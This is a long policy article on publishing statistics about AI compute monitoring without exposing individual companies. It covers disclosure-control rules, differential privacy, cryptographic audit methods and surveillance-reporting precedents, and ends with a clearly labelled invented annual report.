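A total for the world's AI compute would easily pass the rule at p = 10. The companies outside the big five hold 29% of that compute, and the rule requires only a tenth of Google's share of roughly 25%, or about 2.5%. The total would pass even if rivals could already estimate everyone else's holdings to within 20%.

A total is more likely to expose one company when it covers only a few. A government can collect reports only from companies within its jurisdiction, and the US Commerce Department expected at most 15 to exceed the reporting thresholds it proposed in 2024. Breaking the total down by chip type would increase the risk. Epoch AI attributes all the chips that Google designs for itself to Google, so a national total for those chips would be Google's own figure.

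A regulator could count chips twice if it added reports from their owners to reports from their users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, for example, so both sides might report the same chips. If the regulator published separate totals for owners and users, it would have to run the p-percent test on each, because a total for leading developers would cover very few companies.

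A total that would otherwise fail may pass if a company consents to publication. If the company with 60 units in the concentrated industry consents, the regulator only has to protect the others, the largest of which holds 35. The three smallest companies' 5 units exceed 10% of 35, so the total passes. A large cloud provider that already advertises its capacity might well agree. But agencies differ on whether to ask for consent. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, the US agricultural statistics service did not allow it for its farm census.

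### Recovering a hidden number by subtraction

Hiding a risky figure is useless if readers can work it out from the figures around it. In another handbook example, an industry produces 56,600 million euros' worth of goods. The agency publishes the figures for two of the industry's three branches, 47,600 million and 8,002 million, and hides the third. Anyone can subtract the two from the total and get 998 million.

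The agency therefore has to hide a second branch's figure, even though it is harmless. Statisticians call this complementary suppression. The second figure can't be one that readers know to be zero, because they could still find the sensitive figure by subtracting the published figures from the total.

Tables with both rows and columns are harder to protect. This one uses numbers from the Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control, with invented labels.

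| | Region A | Region B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Hidden | Hidden | 7 |
| AI developers | Hidden | Hidden | 3 |
| Other owners | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 16 |

The regulator has hidden four figures, but a reader can still narrow them down. In Region A, cloud providers and developers together hold 9 − 3 = 6 units. Developers hold only 3 units across both regions, so cloud providers must hold between 3 and 6 units there. If the true figure is 6, it equals the reader's upper limit. Agencies use software to calculate these limits for every hidden cell before they publish a large table.

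Subtraction also works across time, which is differencing in its simplest form. Suppose that a regulator publishes a total of 100 units one year and 118 the next. If readers know that one company has joined and that the others' holdings have stayed the same, the newcomer must have

118 − 100 = 18 units.

Each total might pass the p-percent rule on its own, so the regulator also has to test the difference between them. The other companies' holdings will change as they buy chips, but a rival can still estimate the newcomer's holdings, only less precisely. If it knows that the others still hold between 98 and 102 units, it can work out that the newcomer holds between 16 and 20.

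The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology warns that readers may also identify a company's data when an agency hides different cells in its preliminary and final tables. For monthly or quarterly figures, its manual suggests hiding the same cells in every issue. A compute regulator could also leave new companies out of its total until at least three had joined, and say so in a note. The total would be incomplete until then, but readers could not attribute the eventual increase to one company.

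### Bands and delay

A regulator that can't publish an exact total may still be able to publish a band. American companies already use bands to report surveillance demands, and the p-percent rule shows how far a band for compute has to extend. In the concentrated industry, the rule allows an exact total only if the small companies together have at least 6 units. They have 5, so the top of the band must be at least 1 unit above the true total of 100.

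A band of 51 to 100 would therefore fail, despite being 50 units wide, because its top is the true total. The second company could subtract its own 35 and reach the same estimate of 65. With a band of 100 to 149, it would learn only that the largest company holds at most 114, which is 90% above the real figure. The band's position can matter more than its width, and a regulator has to check the band against the real figures each time.

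Publishing totals in bands also weakens differencing. Totals of 100 and 118 both fall between 100 and 149, so the newcomer would not show up, but the public would also miss an 18% rise in compute. The UK's Office for National Statistics has compared a related method, which combines rounding with a minimum threshold, with one that slightly changes the figures in a table. It judged both partly by how much they reduce the data's usefulness.

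Delaying publication protects a company's plans better than it protects the size of its chip holdings. A year-old total reveals little about a model that the developer has since released. But chips stay in use for years, so a rival can estimate current holdings by adding later purchases to an old figure. The p-percent test is therefore still worth running on old totals.

### Adding random noise

All of these methods depend on guesses about what rivals already know. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids those guesses. It adds a random amount to each published figure, which limits what anyone can learn from the figure about a single company, whatever else they know.

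The definition compares two versions of the data that are identical except that one includes a particular company and the other leaves it out. A method satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible published results,

probability with the company ≤ e^ε × probability without it,

and the same holds with the two versions swapped. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) is a number that the regulator chooses. At ε = 1, including the company can make a result at most 2.7 times more or less likely, so seeing the result gives only weak evidence about that company. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

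The usual way to achieve this for a single number is the Laplace mechanism. The regulator calculates the true answer and adds noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise, which is also its average size, is

scale = largest change one company could cause ÷ ε.

One company can change a count of companies by only 1, so the noise scale is 1/ε. At ε = 1, a regulator's published count of five companies would be off by 1 on average, and by more than 3 about 5% of the time. A count of record requests needs more noise if one company can receive many of them. If the limit is 50 requests per company, the scale is 50/ε.

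Publishing a sum of compute requires much more noise, because the noise must be large enough to hide the biggest contribution any company could make. The regulator has to set a limit on that contribution without looking at the data, or the limit could reveal the largest company's holdings. Suppose the regulator sets the limit at 100 units. At ε = 1, the noise has an average size of 100, as large as the true total in the five-company example, so the regulator would publish a negative total about 18% of the time.

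It could reduce the noise by counting at most 10 units from each company. The average noise would fall to 10, but the holdings of 60, 35, 2, 2 and 1 would count as 10, 10, 2, 2 and 1, so the total would fall from 100 to 25. Or it could raise ε to 10, which would also reduce the average noise to 10. But including a company could then make a result up to 22,000 times more likely, so the guarantee would offer almost no protection.

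Repeated publication adds to the problem because each new figure reveals a little more. To keep ε at 1 for a year of quarterly counts, the regulator could allow only 0.25 for each quarter, and the average error in each count would rise to 4.

Differential privacy suits large groups much better than small ones. A random error of one or two would be trivial in a count of 350,000 surveillance targets, but it could make a regulator's zero inspections appear as two. For a handful of companies, publishing a range is usually more honest, because readers can see how uncertain the figure is and trust that the true number lies within the range.

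### The foreign investment committee's report

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the US Treasury chairs, has published statistics about confidential company filings for years. It reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. By law it must keep companies' submissions confidential, including the fact that they submitted anything. Each year it reports to Congress and then issues an unclassified, anonymised version, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). CFIUS (2026) announced the release of its 2025 figures on August 7, 2026, about seven months after the year ended.

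CFIUS handled 347 cases in 2025: 140 short declarations and 207 full notices. It cleared 92 of the declarations outright and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. It investigated 114 of the notices. Companies withdrew 61 notices and later refiled 51 of them. The President issued decisions on two deals.

The committee groups cases by the American company's industry and, separately, by the investor's country. It doesn't apply a minimum count, and many cells contain a single case. Readers can combine the tables to learn more about such a case. For example, one table shows a single notice from a Jordanian investor in 2025, another places it in the finance, information and services sector, and a third shows that the American company worked on critical technology. Someone who had heard rumours of such a deal could be fairly confident that the companies had notified the committee.

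But the committee does not name companies or break down outcomes by country or industry, so readers can't tell from the tables whether it cleared the Jordanian deal, imposed conditions on it, or the companies withdrew. The tables therefore hide the outcome of a filing better than they hide the fact that a company filed.

CFIUS is also much more careful about publishing deal values than case counts, and its main tables give no values. In a separate study of 13 deals by investors from Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, it adds up only the three values that were already public, which total $58.53 billion. Those three deals fall into two sectors, so at least one sector's total must be the exact value of a single deal. If the values had been secret, publishing that table would have broken the rules in the statisticians' manuals.

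The US agricultural statistics service made the same distinction between counts and amounts. It treated the number of farms in a cell as harmless but withheld any amount, such as production, that came from fewer than three farms. A compute regulator would need to be careful about copying that policy, because in such a small industry even a count of one investigation can be damaging.

The committee's figures on its own work expose companies less because they show how much checking took place without revealing which companies were checked. CFIUS reports that its agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, while it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions meant to reduce security risks. In its search for deals that companies had not reported, it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

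The report gives less detail about what the checks found. CFIUS writes that many breaches of its agreements do not lead to a penalty, but does not give the number of breaches. It also withholds the intelligence agencies' assessment of whether foreign governments are coordinating purchases of critical technology companies, saying that any meaningful summary would be classified.

Repeat filings distort some of the counts CFIUS publishes. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but when CFIUS counted each deal once, investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked highest. A compute regulator that counted amended reports as new ones could mislead readers in the same way.

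### Suspicious activity reports

The US Treasury has an easier task with the reports that banks and other businesses file about possible financial crime. Its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) publishes yearly counts by industry, state and type of suspicious activity. There are millions of reports, so most national totals reveal almost nothing about any one bank or customer.

FinCEN also publishes separate data for housing finance enterprises, which are Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks. It can publish figures for such a small group because they are counts of reports rather than sums of money. A sudden rise would still suggest that one of these few institutions had found a problem.

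The total depends on what counts as a report. Thomson Reuters found about 3.8 million reports for 2023 in FinCEN's records, while the official figure was 4.6 million. Jim Richards, a consultant and former bank compliance executive, explained that the lower figure leaves out corrections and follow-up reports on continuing activity.

FinCEN (2024) also discloses that officials searched its database over 2.3 million times in the 2023 fiscal year. A compute regulator could publish a similar number even if only five companies reported to it, because the number of searches doesn't reveal how many chips each company owns.

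## Can outsiders check a count of secret actions?

Outsiders can usually check only whether published figures agree with each other, because the agency that publishes a count also keeps the records behind it. Even this check is rare. Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, compared two official counts of the requests in those letters. For 2021, ODNI reported 39,214 requests and the Justice Department reported 31,825. ODNI's figure was 23% too high. Nobody had publicly pointed out the error before the researchers told ODNI, which agreed to correct it. The researchers also found that the Justice Department had swapped two digits in a figure for 2019.

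Comparing two official totals can expose a typing mistake, but not a national security letter that the FBI never recorded. Cryptographers have designed ways for an agency to prove more about its records while keeping them secret.

### Sealed records and private sums

A *commitment* is a sealed record that its author cannot later change. To make one, an office adds a long random string to a document and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The office publishes only the code. Nobody can recover the document from the code, and the random string stops readers from guessing likely documents and testing each one. If the office later releases the document and the string, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the code matches. The office can't substitute another document, because finding one with the same code is practically impossible.

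A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a hidden record satisfies a rule without revealing anything else about the record. For example, an agency could prove that the email address in its sealed request matches the one in a judge's sealed order, without disclosing the address.

*Secure multiparty computation* lets several offices add up their private numbers without pooling them. Suppose three offices made 4, 7 and 2 requests. Each splits its number into three random-looking parts whose sum, ignoring the hundreds, equals that number.

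| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Sum, ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 61 | 22 | 21 | 4 |
| Office B | 35 | 80 | 92 | 7 |
| Office C | 50 | 9 | 43 | 2 |
| Sum, ignoring hundreds | 46 | 11 | 56 | 13 |

Each office keeps one part of its count and sends one to each of the other two offices. Office A ends up with 61, 35 and 50, from which it can't work out the other offices' counts, 7 and 2. It adds its three numbers, keeps the last two digits, and publishes 46. The other offices do the same and publish 11 and 56. Anyone can add the three published numbers and keep the last two digits to get the total, 13.

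The public also needs to know that the offices used their real figures. They can commit to those figures beforehand with a Pedersen commitment, a type that people can add up while it is still sealed. Each office publishes g raised to the power of its number, multiplied by h raised to a secret random power, where g and h are fixed public values. Multiplying the three commitments gives

g⁴hᵃ × g⁷hᵇ × g²hᶜ = g¹³hᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ.

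The offices work out a + b + c by the same splitting method and publish it alongside the 13. Anyone can then check the equation, which would fail if Office B had committed to 7 but entered 5. Each office must also attach a zero-knowledge proof that its number isn't negative. Otherwise, an office could lower the total by committing to −3.

The method can't hide what readers can work out by subtracting numbers they already know from the total, so a regulator that dealt with only a few companies would still need the statisticians' tests for small groups.

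### A design for the federal courts

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) combines these tools in a system for American criminal investigations. When judges order technology companies to hand over customer data, they often seal the orders and forbid the companies to tell the customers. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget to unseal old orders and that neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance takes place.

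In the proposed system, everyone involved posts to a public ledger that nobody can edit:

- The judge posts a commitment to each order and the date when its seal expires.
- The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
- The company posts a commitment to its response, with a proof that it supplied only the data the order covered.

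When a seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the order and check it against the commitment. The system would also make forgery harder. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Such a forger could not produce a valid proof, because no judge would have posted a matching order. If naming the order would reveal too much, an agency can prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without identifying which.

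To produce national statistics, such as the number of orders sent to Google, each judge splits a figure into twelve parts and sends one to each of twelve federal appeals courts. Eleven parts reveal nothing without the twelfth, so the figure stays secret as long as one court protects its part. The courts' servers then calculate the total together. Frankle and colleagues measured how long this calculation takes.

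| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Add figures from 300 judges who all take part in the whole calculation | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Add figures from 1,000 judges through the twelve appeals courts | Under 20 seconds |
| Create a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Check that a request matches a particular order | A few milliseconds |
| Check that a request matches one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |

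Answering harder questions, such as how many courts sent Google more than ten orders, took tens of minutes with a few hundred judges. The researchers simulated all the courts on one computer with invented data, and the 20-second figure does not include the time judges would need to send in their parts. But courts and companies publish such statistics only once or twice a year, so a much slower system would still be fast enough.

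A more serious weakness is that the researchers assume the courts will enter honest figures. Their design has no step that ties those figures to the judges' sealed orders, though a check like the one in the three-office example could do this.

### Locked data and secret rules

The 2018 system helps the public detect misconduct after it happens. Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh had already proposed a way to prevent some of it. Felten summarised their design in Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*. An investigator can't read a record until a court has issued a valid order for it and published a sealed version of the order. The court can still issue an unjustified order, but it can't later deny having issued it.

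*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes a similar method called transparent decryption. Several automated trustees must each help to decrypt a file, and each helps only after verifying evidence that the log contains the request. At least one company has begun building products based on the idea. Both methods work only if agents have no other way to get the data, because the log will not show, for example, a record that a company employee reads to them over the phone.

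*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) covers cases in which the rule is secret too. Its system can prove that a hidden record complies with a hidden rule, and it prevents officials from back-dating entries. An agency could use it to show that it was following an unreleased FISC ruling, but the public would still need to see the court's opinion to judge whether the rule allowed too much.

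### Why courts have not adopted it

No court appears to have adopted the 2018 system by December 2026. Smith called it a "proof of concept" in a release by MIT CSAIL (2018) and hoped court administrators would embrace it.

Interviews in *WarrInt* (Ukani, Greer and colleagues, 2026) help explain why courts haven't adopted cryptographic checks. Judges may sign orders on paper, and clerks add stamps and case numbers afterwards. Many of the 94 federal districts now require staff to file sealed documents on paper for security, and each district chooses its own technology. Even ordinary digital signatures don't work under these practices. A cryptographic commitment to a whole document would also fail, because a clerk's stamp would change the code computed from it.

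A new compute regulator could avoid these problems by issuing every record request electronically from the start. The proofs would take little computing because they would cover only short log entries. Proving which AI model produced an output takes much more. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that, for the largest models, the extra computing needed is orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable.

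### Actions that nobody logged

All these systems can prove that officials added up the logged actions correctly, but not that they logged every action. If Office B had made nine requests and committed to seven, the public would still verify a total of 13, although the true total was 15. The systems would have missed the FBI's uncounted filter searches in the same way.

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can guarantee a complete log. They expect agencies and companies to check each other, since a company that receives a request missing from the ledger can tell the judge. If both keep quiet, they rely on judges to ask for the ledger entries when prosecutors use the data in court. This last check would do little for compute monitoring, because most record requests would probably never lead to a trial.

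The FBI and phone companies have bypassed the formal process together before. Daily Herald's *Inspector General* reports that from 2003 to 2006 the FBI claimed emergencies in 700 "exigent letters" to obtain calling records for more than 2,000 phone numbers. Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, told a House committee that agents had also requested records by email, phone and post-it note. Phone company employees also gave the FBI what were called "sneak peeks", looking up a number and telling the FBI what records they had, often without anyone documenting the request.

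The FBI's informal requests covered at least 3,500 phone numbers. The inspector general could not establish the full total because the FBI had not tracked its exigent letters or kept copies, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI use of exigent letters* (2010). A public ledger would not have exposed the practice if both the agents and the phone companies had left the requests out.

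### Inspectors who can open the files

Inspectors can find unlogged actions by starting from case files instead of the agency's list. For a 2007 review of national security letters, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General examined 77 FBI case files containing 293 letters and analysed the database the FBI used for its reports to Congress. Officials told the Associated Press that the review found the FBI had under-reported its use of the letters by about 20%, according to JURIST's *DOJ review criticizes FBI underreporting of national security letters* (2007). The inspectors chose the files by judgement rather than at random, so a rate based on that sample would be only a rough estimate for the whole bureau.

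To check a count, outsiders also need direct access to the records. The blog emptywheel quotes a later inspector general's report in which the FBI admitted that it had been giving inspectors incomplete data, because the unit that supplied the data could not open case files marked "sensitive". The FBI offered this as the reason its figures for Congress differed from the inspectors'. That doesn't explain the difference, because leaving out sensitive files should have made the inspectors' count lower than the one for Congress, and it was higher.

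Inspectors at the Justice Department and Britain's IPCO can't reconstruct a phone call that left no record, so an agency's systems need to log searches and requests automatically.

### Comparing government and company counts

When a government demands records from a company, both should have a record of the demand. Albert Gidari, a lawyer at Stanford, used this to test the courts' yearly count of criminal wiretaps. *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up* (Gidari, 2016) reports that the courts counted 3,554 wiretaps for 2014, while the four largest phone carriers counted 10,712. For 2015, the courts counted 4,148 and the carriers 11,633.

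Some of the gap could come from differences in how courts and carriers count wiretaps. Just Security's *The Government's Wiretap Orders Still Don't Add Up* lists several possible differences. The courts count wiretaps that ended during the year, while the carriers count those they carried out. The carriers may also count extensions, or count one order several times if it covers several phones or companies. Gidari did not think these reasons explained a threefold difference.

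After at least 15 years of criticism from lawyers, judges and lawmakers, the judiciary accepted that its count was flawed, according to The Markup's *Federal study acknowledges failures in police surveillance oversight* (2021). Bellon and colleagues note that the courts' internal investigation found the wiretap reports inaccurate and incomplete, partly because of complicated procedures and poor incentives.

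Reporting is still incomplete. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives a total of 1,735 authorised wiretaps. Judges reported 249 federal wiretaps, 29% of the federal total, for which no prosecutor's report was available. Some prosecutors may have delayed their reports to protect ongoing investigations. The office also leaves out wiretaps whose reports fail its quality checks, so the true total may be higher.

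Company counts can also reveal orders that no court issued. Gidari points out that the carrier in the Brooklyn case probably counted the forged wiretap as genuine, while the courts had no record of it. Inspectors could not have found it even by reading every court order.

The same comparison works badly for national security letters because companies can publish their counts only in bands. Bellon and colleagues gathered figures from 41 companies. Even the upper ends of their bands added up to less than the national total, because many recipients publish nothing. The comparison therefore could not show whether the government had left letters out. Only a company total higher than the government's would have shown that it had.

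The researchers found another clue in letters that companies had published after their secrecy orders ended. The letters' file numbers rise roughly in sequence, but they rose faster than the official count of letters. The FBI may have prepared some letters that it never sent, which could explain the mismatch, but ODNI did not comment on it. The companies had published only 0.3% of the letters issued from 2015 to 2020, too few to settle the question.

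A compute regulator could make the comparison much easier by numbering every record request. An independent auditor could then collect the regulator's and the companies' lists in confidence, match them and publish how many requests only one side had recorded. With few companies involved, the auditor could ask all of them. Staff would need to tell companies to record informal requests too, such as phone calls, because the lists could otherwise match even if both left those requests out.

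The auditor would still miss anything officials did entirely within their own systems. A phone company has no record of an FBI agent searching messages the bureau already holds, so only inspectors or insiders can find an unlogged search.

### Protected whistleblowers

An employee may know about an action that both the agency and the company left out of their records. To report it safely, the employee needs legal protection from retaliation and someone outside the agency who is allowed to hear secrets.

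There is less evidence for this check than for the others. Snowden's leaks, which helped prompt ODNI's published counts, reached the public through the press, so they show little about how well a protected official channel would work. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the log is complete, because staff may not realise that anything is missing. Agents who used the FBI's filter had little reason to report it, since the bureau did not consider using it a search.

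## What could a public report on compute monitoring contain?

A compute regulator could put most of its figures into one short yearly report, but nobody appears to have drafted one. The 2025 and 2026 proposals for publishing compute figures mostly cover what companies do with their chips. They cover much less of what officials do with the information they collect, which is the main subject of surveillance transparency reports.

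### Proposals from researchers and companies

The most detailed proposal is meant to let outsiders check whether AI companies have slowed down their research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each company publish what share of its compute went to each use, perhaps every two weeks. In their made-up example, 64% goes to research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serving customers. Because the company publishes only shares, rivals don't learn how many chips it has.

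The company would also publish its method, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 projects that it had classed as doing little to make AI more capable. It would choose these at random, weighted by the compute they used. A mislabelled project that used 20% of that compute would almost certainly be among the 30 (1 − 0.8³⁰ ≈ 99.9%), but one that used 2% would have a 45% chance. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, though they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

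Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes publishing how companies allocate compute. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, would require companies to publish their training compute, because outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, says researchers can't make even a rough estimate of training compute for half of the notable models, mostly the leading ones.

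Other researchers disagree about how much the public should see. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States and China to agree to make nearly everything an AI researcher can see public, including training code. By contrast, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping the evidence of what ran on a company's chips confidential. Inspectors could have a random part of it checked in a secure system, which would release only a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

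The raw reports would be far too revealing to publish. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers tell BIS or accredited auditors, twice a year, how much compute each customer used. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but works at 40% of that speed. The provider would report

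10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 10²⁴ operations.

A rival who saw that line could estimate the size of the customer's latest model.

### Data centre statistics

Governments already collect confidential reports about data centres and publish totals from them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. Officials keep each site's figures confidential and publish totals for each country and for the EU.

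The regulation allows averages for a type or size of data centre in a country to be published only if the category contains at least three data centres. One company could own all three, so an average could still reveal a single company's data. The regulation sets no minimum for publishing a country's total installed power, so that total could expose a company's data if only two companies reported there.

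In November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration proposed a similar yearly survey of about 1,400 data centres and would publish only aggregate results, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The notice doesn't state whether companies would have to answer.

China's system is closer to compute monitoring. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes how operators report their capacity every quarter and officials convert all types of chips into one unit. Inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms, chosen at random. Every operator can therefore work out its approximate minimum chance of a visit, but the government evidently thinks the inspection rate is high enough to deter cheating, or at least harmless to disclose.

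### An invented annual report

Everything in the table below is invented. An imaginary Compute Office monitors 12 companies: six cloud providers, four AI developers and two chip distributors. Each company reports twice a year on the chips it owns. Officials need an independent reviewer's approval before they send a request for records. The office publishes its report on April 1, three months after the end of the year it covers.

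A figure fails the evasion test if a party could use it to estimate its own chance of being caught. It fails the company test if a rival could use it to infer something confidential about a company.

The table also borrows from *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns a Chinese identity system for AI agents. Its researchers plan to sort every figure before release, from those already public, through those that can be given only as a band or a trend, to those that must be withheld. They also promise to name the kinds of data they withhold, which the Compute Office does by giving withheld figures their own rows.

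| Invented figure | Counting unit | Precision | Delay | What the public learns | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reporting* | | | | | |
| 23 of 24 reports received | One half-yearly report from one parent company | Exact | 3 months | Whether companies are reporting | Passes both |
| 3 late, 4 corrected | One report, however often the company corrects it | Exact | 3 months | How reliable the reports are | Passes both |
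| Total compute of 2 to 4 million | Chips owned on December 31, converted to Nvidia H100s | Band | 3 months | Whether the office sees most of the country's compute | Passes both |
| Compute of the four AI developers | The same | Withheld | No release planned | Only that the office holds the figure | Fails the company test |
| *Record requests* | | | | | |
| 50 applications: 9 returned, 2 rejected, 2 withdrawn | One application to the reviewer | Exact | 3 months | How often the reviewer objected | Passes both |
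| 46 requests sent | One demand to one company | Exact | 3 months | How often officials used the power | Passes both |
| 9 companies affected | One parent company that received a request | Exact | 3 months | How widely officials used the power | Passes both |
| 10,000 to 49,999 customers affected | One customer whose records the office received | Band | 3 months | How many customers the requests reached | Passes both if at least three providers have that many customers |
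| 1 request covering over 1,000 customers | One request | Exact | 3 months | Whether officials made bulk requests | Passes both on the same condition |
| 6 narrowed, 2 challenged in court | One request, by its status on December 31 | Exact | 3 months | Whether companies resisted | Passes both |
| Legal basis: 31 routine checks, 13 suspected false reports, 2 emergencies | One request, under its main legal power | Exact | 3 months | Why officials wanted the records | Passes both |
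| Warning signs behind the 13 suspicions | One warning sign in one request | Withheld | No release planned | Only that the office keeps a list | Fails the evasion test |
| *Enforcement* | | | | | |
| 9 site inspections | One visit to one site | Exact | 3 months | Whether inspectors are active | Passes both |
| Inspections by type of company | The same | Exact | 27 months | Which types inspectors neglect | Fails the evasion test if released earlier |
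| 7 inquiries opened, 5 closed | One formal inquiry into one company | Exact | 3 months | Whether the office acts on suspicions | Passes both |
| 0 penalties | One final penalty order | Exact | 3 months | Whether inquiries lead to punishment | Passes both |
| 5 errors by the office | One mistake that wrongly gave officials records or exposed a company's data | Exact | 3 months | How often officials broke the rules | Passes both |
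| Median inquiry of 4 months | Time from opening to closing, for closed inquiries only | Nearest month | 3 months | How quickly the office works | Passes both |

The first row gives the number of reports due as well as the number received, because missing reports can make a total misleading. In Europe, only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026, *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*). A reader who saw a continental total without those percentages would badly underestimate the industry. The Compute Office can't list a company it doesn't know about, but readers can compare its band with outside estimates. If researchers put the country's compute at 8 million H100s, either the office would be missing at least half of it or the researchers' estimate would be wrong.

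Publishing the number of inspections helps readers notice when a regulator is doing less. The law firm Pillsbury noted that US agencies made 40 site visits in 2025 to check on foreign investment agreements, about half of the 79 they made in 2024. Readers could see the drop without learning which companies the agencies visited.

The median needs more care. Suppose the five closed inquiries took 40, 75, 130, 210 and 390 days. The median, 130 days, is the exact length of one company's inquiry, so the office rounds it to four months. The median also leaves out the five inquiries that are still open, three of the seven from this year and two from earlier years. If all five have already lasted more than 210 days, the median for all ten will be over 210 days. The office could warn readers by adding the age of its oldest open inquiry, rounded to the nearest half-year.

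### Safer substitutes for three figures

Publishing the total for the four AI developers would let the second-largest estimate how much compute the largest owns. Suppose the four own the equivalent of 500,000, 100,000, 25,000 and 15,000 H100s, or 640,000 in all. The second-largest could subtract its own 100,000 and conclude that the largest owns at most 540,000, which is 8% above the true figure. It would be safer to publish the band for all 12 companies instead, because it combines the developers' chips with about 2.4 million others.

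The office uses a band even though the exact total of 3 million would easily pass the p-percent rule. A wide band makes it harder for rivals to attribute a year's increase to a provider they know has opened a large site.

A breakdown of inspections by type of company fails the evasion test. Suppose inspectors visited cloud providers six times, developers three times and chip distributors never. Anyone planning to divert chips through a distributor would learn from the breakdown that inspectors had not visited any. The office therefore publishes the total of nine after three months and the breakdown two years later. It has to delay the breakdown every year, because if it delayed only those with zeros, a delay would reveal that inspectors had skipped some type of company.

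Publishing the warning signs that led to requests would show evaders what to avoid. If officials reported that four requests followed unusually high electricity use, for example, someone hiding a data centre might spread its chips over several buildings. Publishing the legal basis for the requests is safer, because it shows that officials suspected a false report in 13 of 46 cases without revealing what made them suspicious.

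### Three counting rules

The office would print its counting rules next to the table. Three of them could read as follows.

1. A request is one demand for records to one company, whether officials make it by letter, email or phone. The same demand to three companies counts as three requests. A reminder doesn't count, but a demand for further records does.
2. A request that covers thousands of customers counts as one request, and the office also counts every customer whose records it receives. It counts each customer once a year, however many requests cover that customer. It publishes the number of requests that covered more than 1,000 customers.
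3. The office prints "0" if nothing happened, "withheld" if it is keeping a figure back, and "not recorded" if its systems can't produce one. It never leaves out a row.

The first rule includes phone calls because officials could otherwise lower the count by making informal requests, as FBI agents did with phone companies in the 2000s.

To see how the second rule works, suppose officials ask a large cloud provider for a list of everyone who rented AI chips that year, and receive 12,400 names. The other 45 requests cover 310 customers, ten of whom are also on the list. The total is

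12,400 + 310 − 10 = 12,700 customers.

That averages 276 customers per request, but the average describes the 46 requests poorly. Publishing only the number of requests would hide the bulk demand, and publishing only the number of customers might suggest that officials had singled out thousands of firms. A report can avoid both problems by giving both numbers and the count of very large requests. The customer total may still be too high if one customer uses two providers under different names.

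The third rule responds to the foreign investment committee's report for 2025. The committee had disclosed five penalties for 2024. The law firm A&O Shearman read the 2025 report as showing no reported penalties, and Pillsbury warned that a report without any penalties doesn't mean there were none. If the report had printed a zero, readers would have known that there were none.

The office also needs to publish how it converts counts of one chip type into another, as Dean and Larsen recommend for companies. If it counts a newer chip as four H100s one year and five the next, a company with 100,000 of them would appear to gain 100,000 H100s without buying anything. When the office changes a ratio, it should recalculate the previous year's total and check that the old and new bands together don't expose a company.

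### Definitions, cases and a confidential annex

Readers can't make much sense of the numbers unless they know how officials interpret the law. Suppose companies must declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then improves it with another 4 × 10²⁵. If officials count this as two runs, both are below the threshold, but if they count it as one, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the developer has to declare it. If officials changed their interpretation, the number of declared runs could double even if companies did nothing differently.

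Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want accounting rules that are hard to game and that don't discourage companies from managing risks. These aims can conflict. If the compute used for safety tests counts towards the threshold, a developer just below it has a reason to test less. If it doesn't count, the developer may label ordinary training as a safety test. The office should therefore publish whether it counts this compute and why.

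"Customer" is just as ambiguous. If a reseller rents 5,000 chips from a cloud provider and sublets them to 40 firms, a report could count one customer or 40. An office that counts only the reseller may never learn who is using the chips.

The office could publish each interpretation within, say, 60 days of adopting it, without waiting for the annual report. The monitored companies have to know the rules to follow them. Officials may worry that publication would show evaders where the gaps are, but the companies' lawyers will find the gaps anyway. The government can close any loophole found in a published definition.

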